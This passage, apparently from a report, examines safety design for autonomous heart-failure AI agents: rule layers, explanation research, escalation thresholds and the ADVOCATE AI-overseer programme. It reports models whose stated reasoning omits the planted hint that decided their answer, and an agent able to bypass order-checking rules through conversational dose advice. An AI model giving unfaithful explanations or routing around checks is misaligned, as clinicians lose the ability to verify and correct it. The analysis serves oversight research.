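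Rules that are each correct on their own can still conflict. Suppose the woman's weight is rising while her kidney function is getting worse. The fluid is a reason to increase her furosemide, but the kidney result may be a reason to reduce it. If any single rule can block an action, the rule layer may block every option and leave her treatment unchanged. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, or the conflict has to go to a clinician. The software therefore has to recognise the deadlock instead of logging two unrelated blocks.

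The rules also won't cover every case. The woman might have switched to a salt substitute, many of which are mostly potassium chloride. No rule mentions salt substitutes, so the change would not be flagged. Blocking whatever the rules do not explicitly permit is the safer default, but it works only for what is entered on the form. If nobody asks about salt, the substitute won't be on the form to trigger the block.

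The model can also bypass the rules in conversation. Telling a patient to take an extra tablet changes treatment just as an order does, but rules that check only orders in the prescribing system would not detect it. A safer design copies dose instructions word for word from an approved order and lets the model explain them.

### The Updoc and Atman designs

The ADVOCATE programme is funding two heart failure agents that use clinical rules differently. Updoc uses rules to check its agent's proposals against approved protocols, according to ARPA-H, while Atman uses them to produce the proposals.

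Updoc's heart failure agent is still in development, but the company already has an FDA-cleared insulin product for adults with type 2 diabetes, which it describes in a summary published with the clearance (FDA, 2025). For each patient, a clinician enters the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, adjustment method and glucose targets. The patient reports readings by voice, chat or keypad, and separate clinical software computes the dose solely from the clinician's protocol.

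The product also limits each adjustment to 20 percent unless the clinician specifies otherwise. It can lower the dose daily, with a clinician's review after repeated cuts, but can raise it only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not list, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This default is safer, but it leads some patients to make an unnecessary call.

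Updoc did no clinical testing for this clearance. It submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and argued that the product was equivalent to an older dose calculator. The company may make certain later changes without a new application, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires those changes to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same input always gives the same dose. Imported data must also match manual entries exactly, with no errors in unit conversion. This requirement would catch a mix-up of pounds and kilograms during import, but it would not catch a potassium result that was copied correctly but is seven weeks old.

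In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Sharif Vakili, a physician and Updoc's chief executive, described the arrangement as permission given ahead of time: "I've neatly bounded what it's allowed to do." This is bounded delegation on the scale from A0 to A4. Vakili also said that physicians still double-check the system because unknowns come up in real clinics that don't come up in studies.

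Insulin is a comparatively easy case for rules because it involves one kind of drug and one main number to follow. The planned heart failure agent would adjust several medicines, change diets and recommend rehabilitation, using scales, blood pressure cuffs and health records (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). The insulin clearance is therefore weak evidence that a rules system can cover heart failure.

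ARPA-H's *Safety-First Autonomous Cardiovascular Care* gives Atman's award the subtitle "A Hybrid Deterministic-Agentic Architecture". The language model interprets records and talks with patients by telephone and chat. By the company's count, in an announcement carried by Hodson, the decision engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of a medicine with a reason to use it, and 6,900 schedules for changing doses. The engine checks for reasons not to give a medicine before proposing it. For each recommendation, it records the logic, the evidence and a hazard class from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management.

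Starting from the rules should make omissions less likely, because an engine that checks every patient against its criteria can find a missing medicine even if the conversation never mentions it, which a filter on the model's proposals can't do. But Atman's language model still interprets the records, so a false input does as much damage as it would at Updoc. The engine is also too large for anyone to check by hand for conflicts, because its nine thousand criteria form about 40 million possible pairs, though most are unrelated. The published counts don't measure how often the engine is right.

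### Comparisons with the bare model

In a much-cited study of cancer care, Ferber and colleagues (*Nature Cancer*, 2025) gave the language model GPT-4 tools for analysing scans and tissue slides, a database of cancer mutations, literature search and guideline retrieval. On 20 realistic patient cases, this agent was 87.2 percent accurate, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-4 alone. *The Agentic Shift* gives the agent's accuracy as roughly 90 percent and treats the result as a sign of potential rather than readiness for clinical use.

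That caution is right for reasons beyond the small sample. A score of 30.3 percent cannot be a share of 20 cases, since six of 20 is exactly 30 percent. It must be a share of smaller items, such as the points that experts expected in each answer, and several points from one patient are not independent tests. GPT-4 alone also lacked the tools for reading slides and scans, so part of the gap reflects access to information rather than better reasoning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do better unaided, which would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. Even with retrieval, around one in five of the agent's citations did not properly support the statement attached to it.

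The evidence for calculators is clearer. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000 trials on 48 medical calculations. Tools built for each calculation cut wrong answers from 88 to 16 percent for LLaMa-based models and from 64 to 4.8 percent for GPT-based models. They helped more than retrieval or a general code interpreter. Stronger models make fewer arithmetic errors, but a calculator takes almost no effort to include, so there is little reason to leave one out.

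Studies from 2026 give less evidence about the separate parts. A benchmark by Liu and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised in *The Agentic Shift*, found fabricated content in about 30 percent of clinical scenarios even after better prompts and output filters. That is a reason not to rely on instructions to the model as the main safeguard. *Design and architecture of a generative AI supported nonphysician delivered model* (Navarese and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 60 patients newly diagnosed with heart failure. One group had visits every two weeks from nonmedical staff, guided by an assistant that combined a language model with retrieval. The other had standard care from doctors or nurses. After 12 weeks, the group with the assistant was on better treatment in every class of medicine and had fewer hospital stays.

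This result is encouraging, and closer to the invented clinic than anything in oncology. But the trial compared two ways of delivering care, so it can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the model, the prompts or the visits. The team found no safety disagreements between the assistant and clinicians, but 60 patients are too few to rule out rare, dangerous disagreements.

Neither the oncology test nor the calculator test included a layer that blocks actions. The closest evidence for fixed clinical rules is a Stanford trial of a voice agent that adjusted insulin by protocol. Updoc's founders worked on this research system before they had a company. The trial enrolled only 32 people with uncontrolled diabetes. After two months, 81 percent of the agent's group had their glucose under control, compared with 25 percent of the group receiving usual care, Vakili told Healthcare Innovation.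 The agent's group also had five times as many prescription adjustments, and Vakili credits the result to the greater amount of care. The trial had no group with an unrestricted model, so it shows that a simple protocol can help when applied often, but not whether a freer agent would have done better.

### The argument that rules hold back a stronger model

Critics of fixed thresholds have a good case. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* argues that threshold-based systems miss clinical context, so they produce too many alerts and clinicians ignore them. A specialist might know that a patient's potassium has been 5.1 for years without trouble, or that a damaged blood sample explains today's 5.6. The specialist might also add a potassium binder and continue the spironolactone. A capable model could reach the same conclusions from the record, but the rule would still block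 it.

The objection gets stronger as models improve. Suppose the clinic's rules block 30 sound proposals in every 1,000. If the model also makes 50 unsafe proposals and the rules stop 40 of them, most blocks are useful. If a better model makes only two unsafe proposals, nearly every block stops a sound one, and clinicians will learn to dismiss the blocks. Blocking sound dose increases also does harm, because so few heart failure patients reach their target doses.

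Atman's chief executive, Rahul Patel, concedes in Hodson's article that writing cardiology out as rules is "slower and less fashionable" than training a model. He argues that nobody should let a language model act alone on reasoning that people cannot examine. Atman uses this argument to sell its product, but that doesn't make it wrong. If an unrestricted model raises a patient's spironolactone dose at a potassium of 5.6, the clinic has to judge whether the model's stated reason was the real one, whereas if a rule allowed the increase, the clinic can read the rule and change it.

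A block at A2 sends the case to a clinician, who can still approve the increase after reading about the damaged sample. Thirty extra reviews may be worth doing to stop two serious errors, at least if the clinic has someone free to do them. Otherwise, a block causes a delay of days, and the critics' argument is much harder to answer.

A stronger model can be useful even if it cannot overrule the rules. In the outdated potassium case, the rule could not read the scanned letter, but a good model could have found the 5.6 in it. The clinic could therefore let the model stop an order that the rules would pass, while letting only a clinician release one that the rules have blocked. The clinic would then lose some of the benefit of the model's good judgement about exceptions. To find out how much, it can record how often clinicians overrule each rule and what happens to those patients afterwards.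 If clinicians overrule the 5.0 limit nine times in ten and the patients do well, the cardiologist has reason to rewrite the limit.

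## Giving the clinician reasons that can be checked

A clinician who has to approve an order, or overrule a block, needs to see the reasons for it. US device law also makes a reviewable basis a condition for exempting decision-support software. But people use the word "explanation" for four quite different things:

- A model simple enough to read: the clinician can redo the whole calculation by hand, such as a potassium of 5.6 against a limit of 5.0. This won't reveal that the potassium result is seven weeks old, and nobody can read thousands of simple rules as a whole.
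- An after-the-fact account of a complex model: a second method estimates what influenced the first, for instance by colouring the parts of an X-ray that counted most towards a diagnosis. The clinician can check whether the coloured area is medically relevant, but not what the model made of it, and the estimate itself may be wrong.
- A language model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought: the clinician can compare each statement with the record and judge whether the argument is sound. A sound argument may still have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.
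- A trace that links each claim to a record entry or a guideline passage: the clinician can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. A source about the right drug may not settle the question, though, and a trace can leave out a fact that matters.

### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complex or too secret for people to follow. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use the explanation as the model and wouldn't need the black box. Every explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matches the model in 90 percent of cases, a clinician can't tell whether a given patient is in the other 10 percent.

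An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict reoffending, and their model depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may not use race, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

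Rudin argues that developers working with structured data and meaningful variables don't have to give up accuracy to get a model people can understand. Many accept a black box because they expect it to be more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the results helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

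Rudin's argument for readable models applies to about half of the heart failure agent's job. Weight, potassium and current dose are structured data, so a readable rule may well choose the dose as accurately as any other method. But the agent must also interpret free text such as "My shoes feel tight", and no readable model does that nearly as well as a large language model. Rudin wrote before clinics had such models, and concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. A hybrid agent that uses readable rules for the dose and a language model for the conversation seems about right, provided the clinician can check what the language model passed to the rules.

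### False reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that after-the-fact explanations show which inputs mattered most but not what the model learned about them, so people come away thinking that the model reasons as they do. They recommended thorough validation of the model instead, according to the summary of their argument in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026). Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* the same year and called the result "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

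In 2022, researchers compared seven methods for producing heat maps, the coloured overlays on X-rays, with human experts on ten common conditions. The results suggest that the maps do worse than clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Some practices were already using the maps for quality assurance. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, said the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

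Defenders of explanation methods reply that every technology fails sometimes, and that people who know how a method fails can still use it. This argument works well for developers, because an engineer who looks at heat maps for thousands of X-rays may discover that a model is relying on the wrong part of the image, even if no single map is trustworthy. Explanations are also meant to fill a gap left by validation, which measures how often a model is right on average, while the reviewing clinician must decide about one patient.

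Researchers can test whether explanations help clinicians with an individual patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases had no AI predictions, to set a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the team had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

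One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heat maps, which highlights bones instead of lungs because bone density reveals age. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0 percent baseline |
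|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7-point recovery would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The study tested only heat maps, on written cases, so it doesn't show whether text or linked sources would protect clinicians better.

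### What later studies found

Later results are mixed. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, leave it unchanged or lower it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that whether the AI was right and what the clinician thought of AI beforehand had more consistent effects than explanations did.

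Linked sources should work better than heat maps, because a physician can read them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested linked sources with CORA, a dermatology assistant that retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

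The sources helped indicate whether CORA was right. It answered correctly on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters found at least one source supportive, and on 65.8 percent of the rest. Apparent support was dangerous when CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right. In those cases, physicians who thought a source supported CORA kept their correct answer only 8 times out of 23, compared with 23 times out of 25 for those who saw no support.

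That comparison rests on 48 decisions. Physicians also rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have seen more support in the passages than was there. No group saw the answers without sources, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the sources. It also required every physician to rate every source, whereas a busy clinician will probably look less carefully. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that warn when the search found little and show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

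An agent can also show which tools it used. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three physicians 315 cases with images, mostly from exams and textbooks. OpenAI's o3 answered each case with and without its tools, and the older GPT-4o answered it too. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heart. Without tools, o3 chose adenosine, the usual drug. When it used its tools, it found a guideline warning against adenosine in asthma and chose verapamil instead, and the physician could see the guideline.

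The physicians preferred the reasoning with visible tool use in 84 percent of cases. When that version's answer was wrong, they still ranked it first 23.9 percent of the time, compared with 27.4 percent for o3 without tools. The difference could easily be chance, since the two versions gave 205 and 245 wrong answers, respectively. The physicians also had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often a physician would act on an error. Visible tool use greatly increased physicians' trust, but there is no clear evidence that it made them better at rejecting mistakes.

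### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors. A careful reader might catch such errors, but it is harder to notice when every statement is true and the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

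Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically meaningful details in exam questions and checked whether the model's reasoning and answer changed too. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". The model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, 72.9 percent of such edits changed neither the answer nor anything relevant in the reasoning.

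Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so an unchanged answer is often fine. The reasoning is more worrying because it often ignored the new detail, which means a clinician would be reading an argument about a slightly different patient. The team also found that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy unchanged. But the 11 models were small, and many exam questions depend more on recall than on step-by-step reasoning, so the percentage probably doesn't carry over to a current model working through a patient's record.

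Afolabi and colleagues tested three larger commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 100 exam questions, each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that supported each step. The team then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time, and only about 10 percent of the removals changed the answer. This is limited evidence that the models misreported their reasoning, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A model that reported its reasoning accurately could lose one clue and still answer correctly.

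In their other, more troubling experiment, the team added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in about half of the cases. Newer models may be less affected by such hints, but patient records contain many of them. If a visiting doctor's note from last month reads "probably needs 80 mg", the agent may propose 80 mg because of the note but give the patient's weight as the reason.

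Researchers disagree about how to measure this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that the score depends on which classifier assigns it, and another arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but a clinic doesn't need them to know that a model can write a convincing explanation that leaves out what decided its answer.

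### Two explanations for 80 mg of furosemide

On Wednesday, the invented agent proposes to double the furosemide of the woman with swollen ankles for three days. It could send the clinician this:

> The patient shows signs of fluid overload, with new ankle swelling and a weight gain of 2 kg over five days. She is taking her medicines as prescribed, her blood pressure is adequate, and her potassium and kidney function are stable. A short increase in furosemide to 80 mg daily is appropriate and in line with current guidelines.

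A busy clinician could approve this in ten seconds. But "stable" hides the dates of the blood tests, "as prescribed" rests on her answer to one question, and "current guidelines" could mean anything. Alternatively, the software could send a list:

| Claim | Source | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight up 2 kg in five days | Home scale, readings linked | To Monday | No reading since |
| Ankles swollen, not breathless lying down | Her messages, linked | Monday | No examination |
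| No missed tablets | Her reply, linked | Monday | No check of pharmacy refills |
| Blood pressure 124/76 | Home cuff | Monday | Single reading |
| Potassium 4.4 mmol/L, normal kidney function | Laboratory result | Blood drawn Tuesday | None |
| Three days at double dose allowed | Clinic's furosemide rule, linked | Current version | None |
| Medicines bought without a prescription | No source | None | The agent did not ask |

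The last row is the most useful because it prompts the clinician to ring the woman, who mentions the supermarket ibuprofen. Stopping the ibuprofen may matter more than raising the furosemide. The software should produce this row from a fixed checklist, because a language model that fails to ask about ibuprofen will probably also fail to report the omission. The values and dates should come straight from the record, as they do for the rule layer.

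The clinician can use the listed evidence to judge whether 80 mg is right for this patient, even though the list doesn't show why the model proposed that dose. Approval therefore depends much less on whether the model's explanation of its proposal is faithful. Faithfulness still matters to the developer, who needs to know how the model will behave with future patients.

### Earlier actions and next steps

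The reviewer also needs to see the history behind a proposal, including earlier dose changes, blocked drafts and anything the agent has told the patient, because even a good list describes only a single moment. Suppose the agent had already raised the woman's furosemide from 20 to 40 mg ten days earlier, with another clinician's approval. Going from 40 to 80 mg now would make a fourfold increase in under two weeks, though the step looks modest on its own. Swelling that gets worse despite a higher dose may also have another cause.

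The planned steps matter as much. If the screen shows that the only follow-up to the dose increase is a weight check on Saturday, the clinician can add a blood test on Friday. The clinician can also ask what will return the dose to 40 mg on the fourth day, and whether the agent will propose 120 mg if the patient's weight hasn't fallen.

When several agents share the work, people may understand each agent separately but be unable to reconstruct how they reached a result together, even from a complete list of steps. Xie and colleagues call this compound opacity. One remedy in their review is to record the agents' messages to each other in plain language. Language models write these messages, so the log also needs the actual values and tool calls. Yan and colleagues note that even a visible tool call doesn't explain why the agent chose that tool, and that a search the agent never ran leaves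 no trace. They also found that newer models don't show users individual tool calls, so the clinic's own software has to record them.

### What to put on the screen

Readable rules and linked claims are the most useful for review, because a clinician can use them to find a particular error, such as an old result or a guideline passage about another condition. Links help only if the cited sources support the claims. In the CORA study, physicians judged only 60.6 percent of the cited sources supportive. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess the traceability of evidence less consistently than they assess accuracy, so a vendor may not know how often its own product's sources support its claims. A clinic should ask for that figure before buying.

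Heat maps and fluent paragraphs have done more to raise trust than to help people find errors. The clinic in the example would do better to leave the paragraph off the approval screen, or at least put it below the list. This advice is an inference from other tasks, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of screen for a dose change.

The clinic can test whether clinicians use the reasons on its screen with a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons attached to a recommended insulin dose without telling the clinicians. If the cardiologist's team approves furosemide changes in a simulation just as readily when the reasons are shuffled, it isn't using them.

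## Setting when the agent must hand over a case

An approval screen helps only with the cases that reach it. At A3 the agent acts alone, and it also decides every day which messages need no clinician. In those cases the patient depends on escalation, where the agent hands the case to a clinician instead of acting on it. Errors go through if the clinic's rule escalates too few cases, while escalating too many gives clinicians back the work they bought the agent to do.

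### Fixed triggers

The simplest rule is a list of triggers. The invented clinic might require a handover when potassium is above 5.5, when a patient faints or has chest pain, when a result the agent needs is missing, or when the patient asks for a person. Ordinary code can check most of these regardless of how confident the language model is, and the clinic can test each trigger before release. The clinic also needs to decide where each trigger sends the case. Chest pain should produce an instruction to call an ambulance, while a question about travel vaccines can wait in Monday's queue.

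Like the rule layer, a list of triggers misses cases nobody foresaw, and the model still has to detect some of the triggers on it. For example, a patient might describe chest pain as "like somebody sitting on me", which a search for the words "chest pain" would miss. The clinic should let the model err towards escalating in these cases, because a needless phone call takes only a few minutes.

### A confidence threshold

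For cases that nobody foresaw, the agent can attach a confidence score to each decision and hand over any case that scores below a threshold. Two numbers describe the result: coverage, which is the share of cases the agent keeps, and the error rate, which is the share of those kept cases that it gets wrong.

Suppose the clinic is considering A3 for small furosemide changes and tests the agent on 1,000 past cases. The agent gets 40 wrong, or 4 percent. The clinic then escalates the 200 cases in which the agent was least certain, which include 30 of the 40 errors. The agent keeps 800 cases with 10 errors, so coverage is 80 percent and the error rate among cases kept is 1.25 percent. The agent had 170 of the 200 escalated cases right, and the other 30 remain errors unless clinicians correct them.

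All this assumes that the confidence means something. An agent is well calibrated if the proposals it marks as 95 percent certain are right about 95 percent of the time. Suppose a threshold of 90 percent picked out those 200 cases. Here is what the same threshold might do with worse confidence scores, and what happens if the scores have no connection with the errors:

| The agent's confidence | Cases escalated | Errors among them | Error rate among cases kept |
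|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 200 | 30 | 10 of 800, or 1.25% |
| Too high, but in the right order | 50 | 12 | 28 of 950, or 2.9% |
| Unrelated to the errors | 200 | 8 | 32 of 800, or 4% |

If an agent overstates its confidence, the clinic can correct for this by comparing that confidence with results on past cases and raising the threshold below which the agent hands over a case. No threshold helps when the agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, because it then hands over the same share of its correct proposals as of its wrong ones.

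A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in one group of patients. If 100 of the 800 patients have advanced kidney disease and 8 of the 10 remaining errors occur among them, their error rate is 8 percent, while everyone else's is about 0.3 percent. The clinic would do better to use a fixed trigger that escalates all patients with advanced kidney disease.

The threshold for handing over a case depends on how much worse a mistake would be than a handover. If the clinic judges a wrong dose to be 20 times as bad as a handover, the agent should hand over the case whenever the chance of a wrong dose is above 1 in 20. That ratio changes over a weekend without staff cover, so the threshold should change too.

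### Disagreement between runs

When a language model is prompted for its confidence in an answer, the number it gives is often too high. Savage and colleagues (2025) found this on medical questions in *Large Language Model Uncertainty Proxies*, though the models they tested are now old. They also found that comparing several answers to the same question separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did.

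Comparing runs would help with agent B from the earlier example, which makes errors at random in 10 percent of cases, but not with agent A, which fails on the same ten patients every time. Suppose the clinic runs each agent five times per patient and has it hand over the case unless at least four runs give the same dose. Agent B would then hand over about 8 patients in 100 and make almost no errors on the rest, while agent A would hand over none and still make all ten errors.

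Real agents make some errors consistently and others only in some runs, so agreement between runs is useful but weak evidence that an answer is right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. They grouped sampled answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer counted as agreement, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. Given one wrong and one right answer, the measure ranked the wrong one as more uncertain about 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent without the grouping and 50 percent by chance. They say it won't find errors a model makes consistently. Comparing runs is easier for the clinic's agent because it fills in a form, so the software only has to compare drug and dose.

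### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's uncertainty into a list of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one. A clinic takes, say, 499 past cases in which a panel of cardiologists agreed on the right dose. It scores each case, with a higher score when the model gave the panel's dose a lower probability. For a chance of at least 95%, it sorts the scores and takes the 475th smallest as the cutoff, because (499 + 1) × 0.95 = 475. For a new patient, the agent lists every dose that scores at or below the cutoff. If the list holds exactly one dose, the agent goes ahead; otherwise it hands the case over.

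The probability that the list contains the dose the panel would have chosen is at least 95 percent. This holds even for a bad model, which produces long lists and escalates most of its cases. The method assumes only that the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

The 95 percent is an average over all patients, so the lists could fail much more often for people with kidney disease. The average also includes the lists the agent escalates, so the error rate among the cases it keeps can be higher than 5 percent. Of 1,000 lists, about 50 may lack the right dose. If 600 of the lists hold a single dose and all 50 failures are among them, the agent is wrong in 50 of the 600 cases it keeps, or 8.3 percent. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a related method that directly bounds the error rate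 among the cases kept, which is closer to what a clinic wants to know.

Both guarantees stop holding when new cases no longer resemble the old ones. This could happen if the clinic takes on patients from another county or the vendor updates the model. The agent can also cause the change, because after some months its patients are on doses that it chose. The method gives no warning of this, so someone has to keep checking the lists against new cases that clinicians have judged.

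### Comparing the agent with the clinician

A threshold on the agent's confidence doesn't account for how accurate the clinician would be. If the agent is wrong in 10 percent of a group of cases and the clinician in 15 percent, handing those cases over makes care worse. If the agent is wrong in 4 percent and the clinician in 1 percent, a handover helps even though the agent seems fairly safe. A method called learning to defer trains a rule to make this comparison and hand over a case when the agent's expected error exceeds the clinician's by enough to outweigh the burden of a handover.

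The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) presented in *Nature Medicine* before clinics had language-model agents. From the AI score, clinician's opinion and confirmed diagnosis for each of a set of past scans, CoDoC learns the score ranges in which the AI is more reliable than the clinician, and it hands all other cases to the clinician. It doesn't process the scans themselves, so a hospital could add it to an AI product it had already bought. On UK breast screening data, CoDoC gave 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual reading by two clinicians with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. On tuberculosis X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent for three of five commercial AI systems.

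These results are strong, but the team used old data to calculate what would have happened, and no clinician worked with the system. A radiologist who knows that a machine has sent over only the hard cases may read them differently. The rule also learns the habits of particular clinicians, so it may work less well when staff change.

The idea is harder to apply to heart failure because no test can confirm whether 60 or 80 mg of furosemide was right, the way a biopsy can confirm whether a scan showed cancer. The clinic would have to train the rule on a panel's opinions, and would need enough opinions to estimate the clinicians' errors as well as the agent's.

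### How often language models guess

All of these rules assume that the software can hand over a case when it is uncertain, but by default many language models answer anyway. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to measure this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test subtracts marks for wrong answers because the firm reasoned that having no penalty rewards guessing. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question incorrectly than correctly.

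Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model reason longest. Its late October figures were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a 59 percent rate gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines to answer 16, while one with a 4 percent rate gets about 2 wrong.

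Some of the test's questions are about health, but none involves a patient, and a model that guesses at an obscure fact may still send a fainting patient to a nurse. The results are still relevant to clinics because they show how much behaviour can change from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent in September, against 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A vendor that updates the model could therefore change how often the agent hands over cases, even if the clinic's written threshold stays the same.

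*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) is closer to clinical use, as it tests models on medical exam questions using conformal prediction. Accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain helped, while larger models and cleverer prompts made little difference. Exam questions are very different from a patient's messages, but the remedy is easy to apply. The form the agent fills in should have a box for "hand over" beside the boxes for drug and dose.

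### ADVOCATE and the end of approving everything

Checking the agent's confidence still relies partly on the agent to supervise itself. ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme is funding a separate AI system, which it calls an "overseer", to supervise the agent instead. The programme aims to get FDA authorisation for a heart failure agent monitored by the overseer, and to plan how ordinary health systems can use both.

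ARPA-H first wanted the clinical agent to treat both people with heart failure and people recovering from heart attacks. According to a consultancy's summary, *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program* (Apadula), an amendment narrowed the agent to heart failure and made a high degree of automation a main criterion for choosing teams. ARPA-H also tells applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that "more automation is preferred", and lets them decide how to show that the agent is safe.

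The call for proposals sets out 39 months of work, although ARPA-H's award announcement describes a four-year programme. The first 12 months are for prototypes and the next 12 for preparing the products for the FDA. In the last 15, health systems randomise patients to the agent or usual care. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente lead the work in health systems.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the outside evaluator, tests the agents on synthetic patients from month 9 and with people from month 21, comparing the clinical agent with cardiologists. If the months are counted from the awards in September 2026, those tests would start around June 2027 and June 2028, and the programme would end around December 2029. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. By the second round, it wants a rate of serious errors below 3 percent for the clinical agent, and correct triage more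 than 95 percent of the time.

ARPA-H says it wants to use the supervisor to move beyond having clinicians approve a model's outputs before they affect care. The supervisor would assess each output for risk (including the risk of doing nothing), accuracy and uncertainty, then let it proceed or send it to a clinician. It could also stop the clinical agent and put it into a safe mode. Health systems would still have to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. On the earlier scale, much of the work would move from A2 to A3, and an AI would choose most of the cases that a human sees.

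Google's g-AMIE, an earlier research system, interviews patients before a consultation. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes a separate guardrail agent meant to keep individual medical advice out of the conversation. Here too, one AI checks another, but a physician then makes every clinical decision, including the diagnosis and plan.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns, Fierce Healthcare reported. Whether the ADVOCATE design lacks clear oversight depends on how many errors the supervisor lets through, which nobody has measured yet.

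### Stanford's three stages

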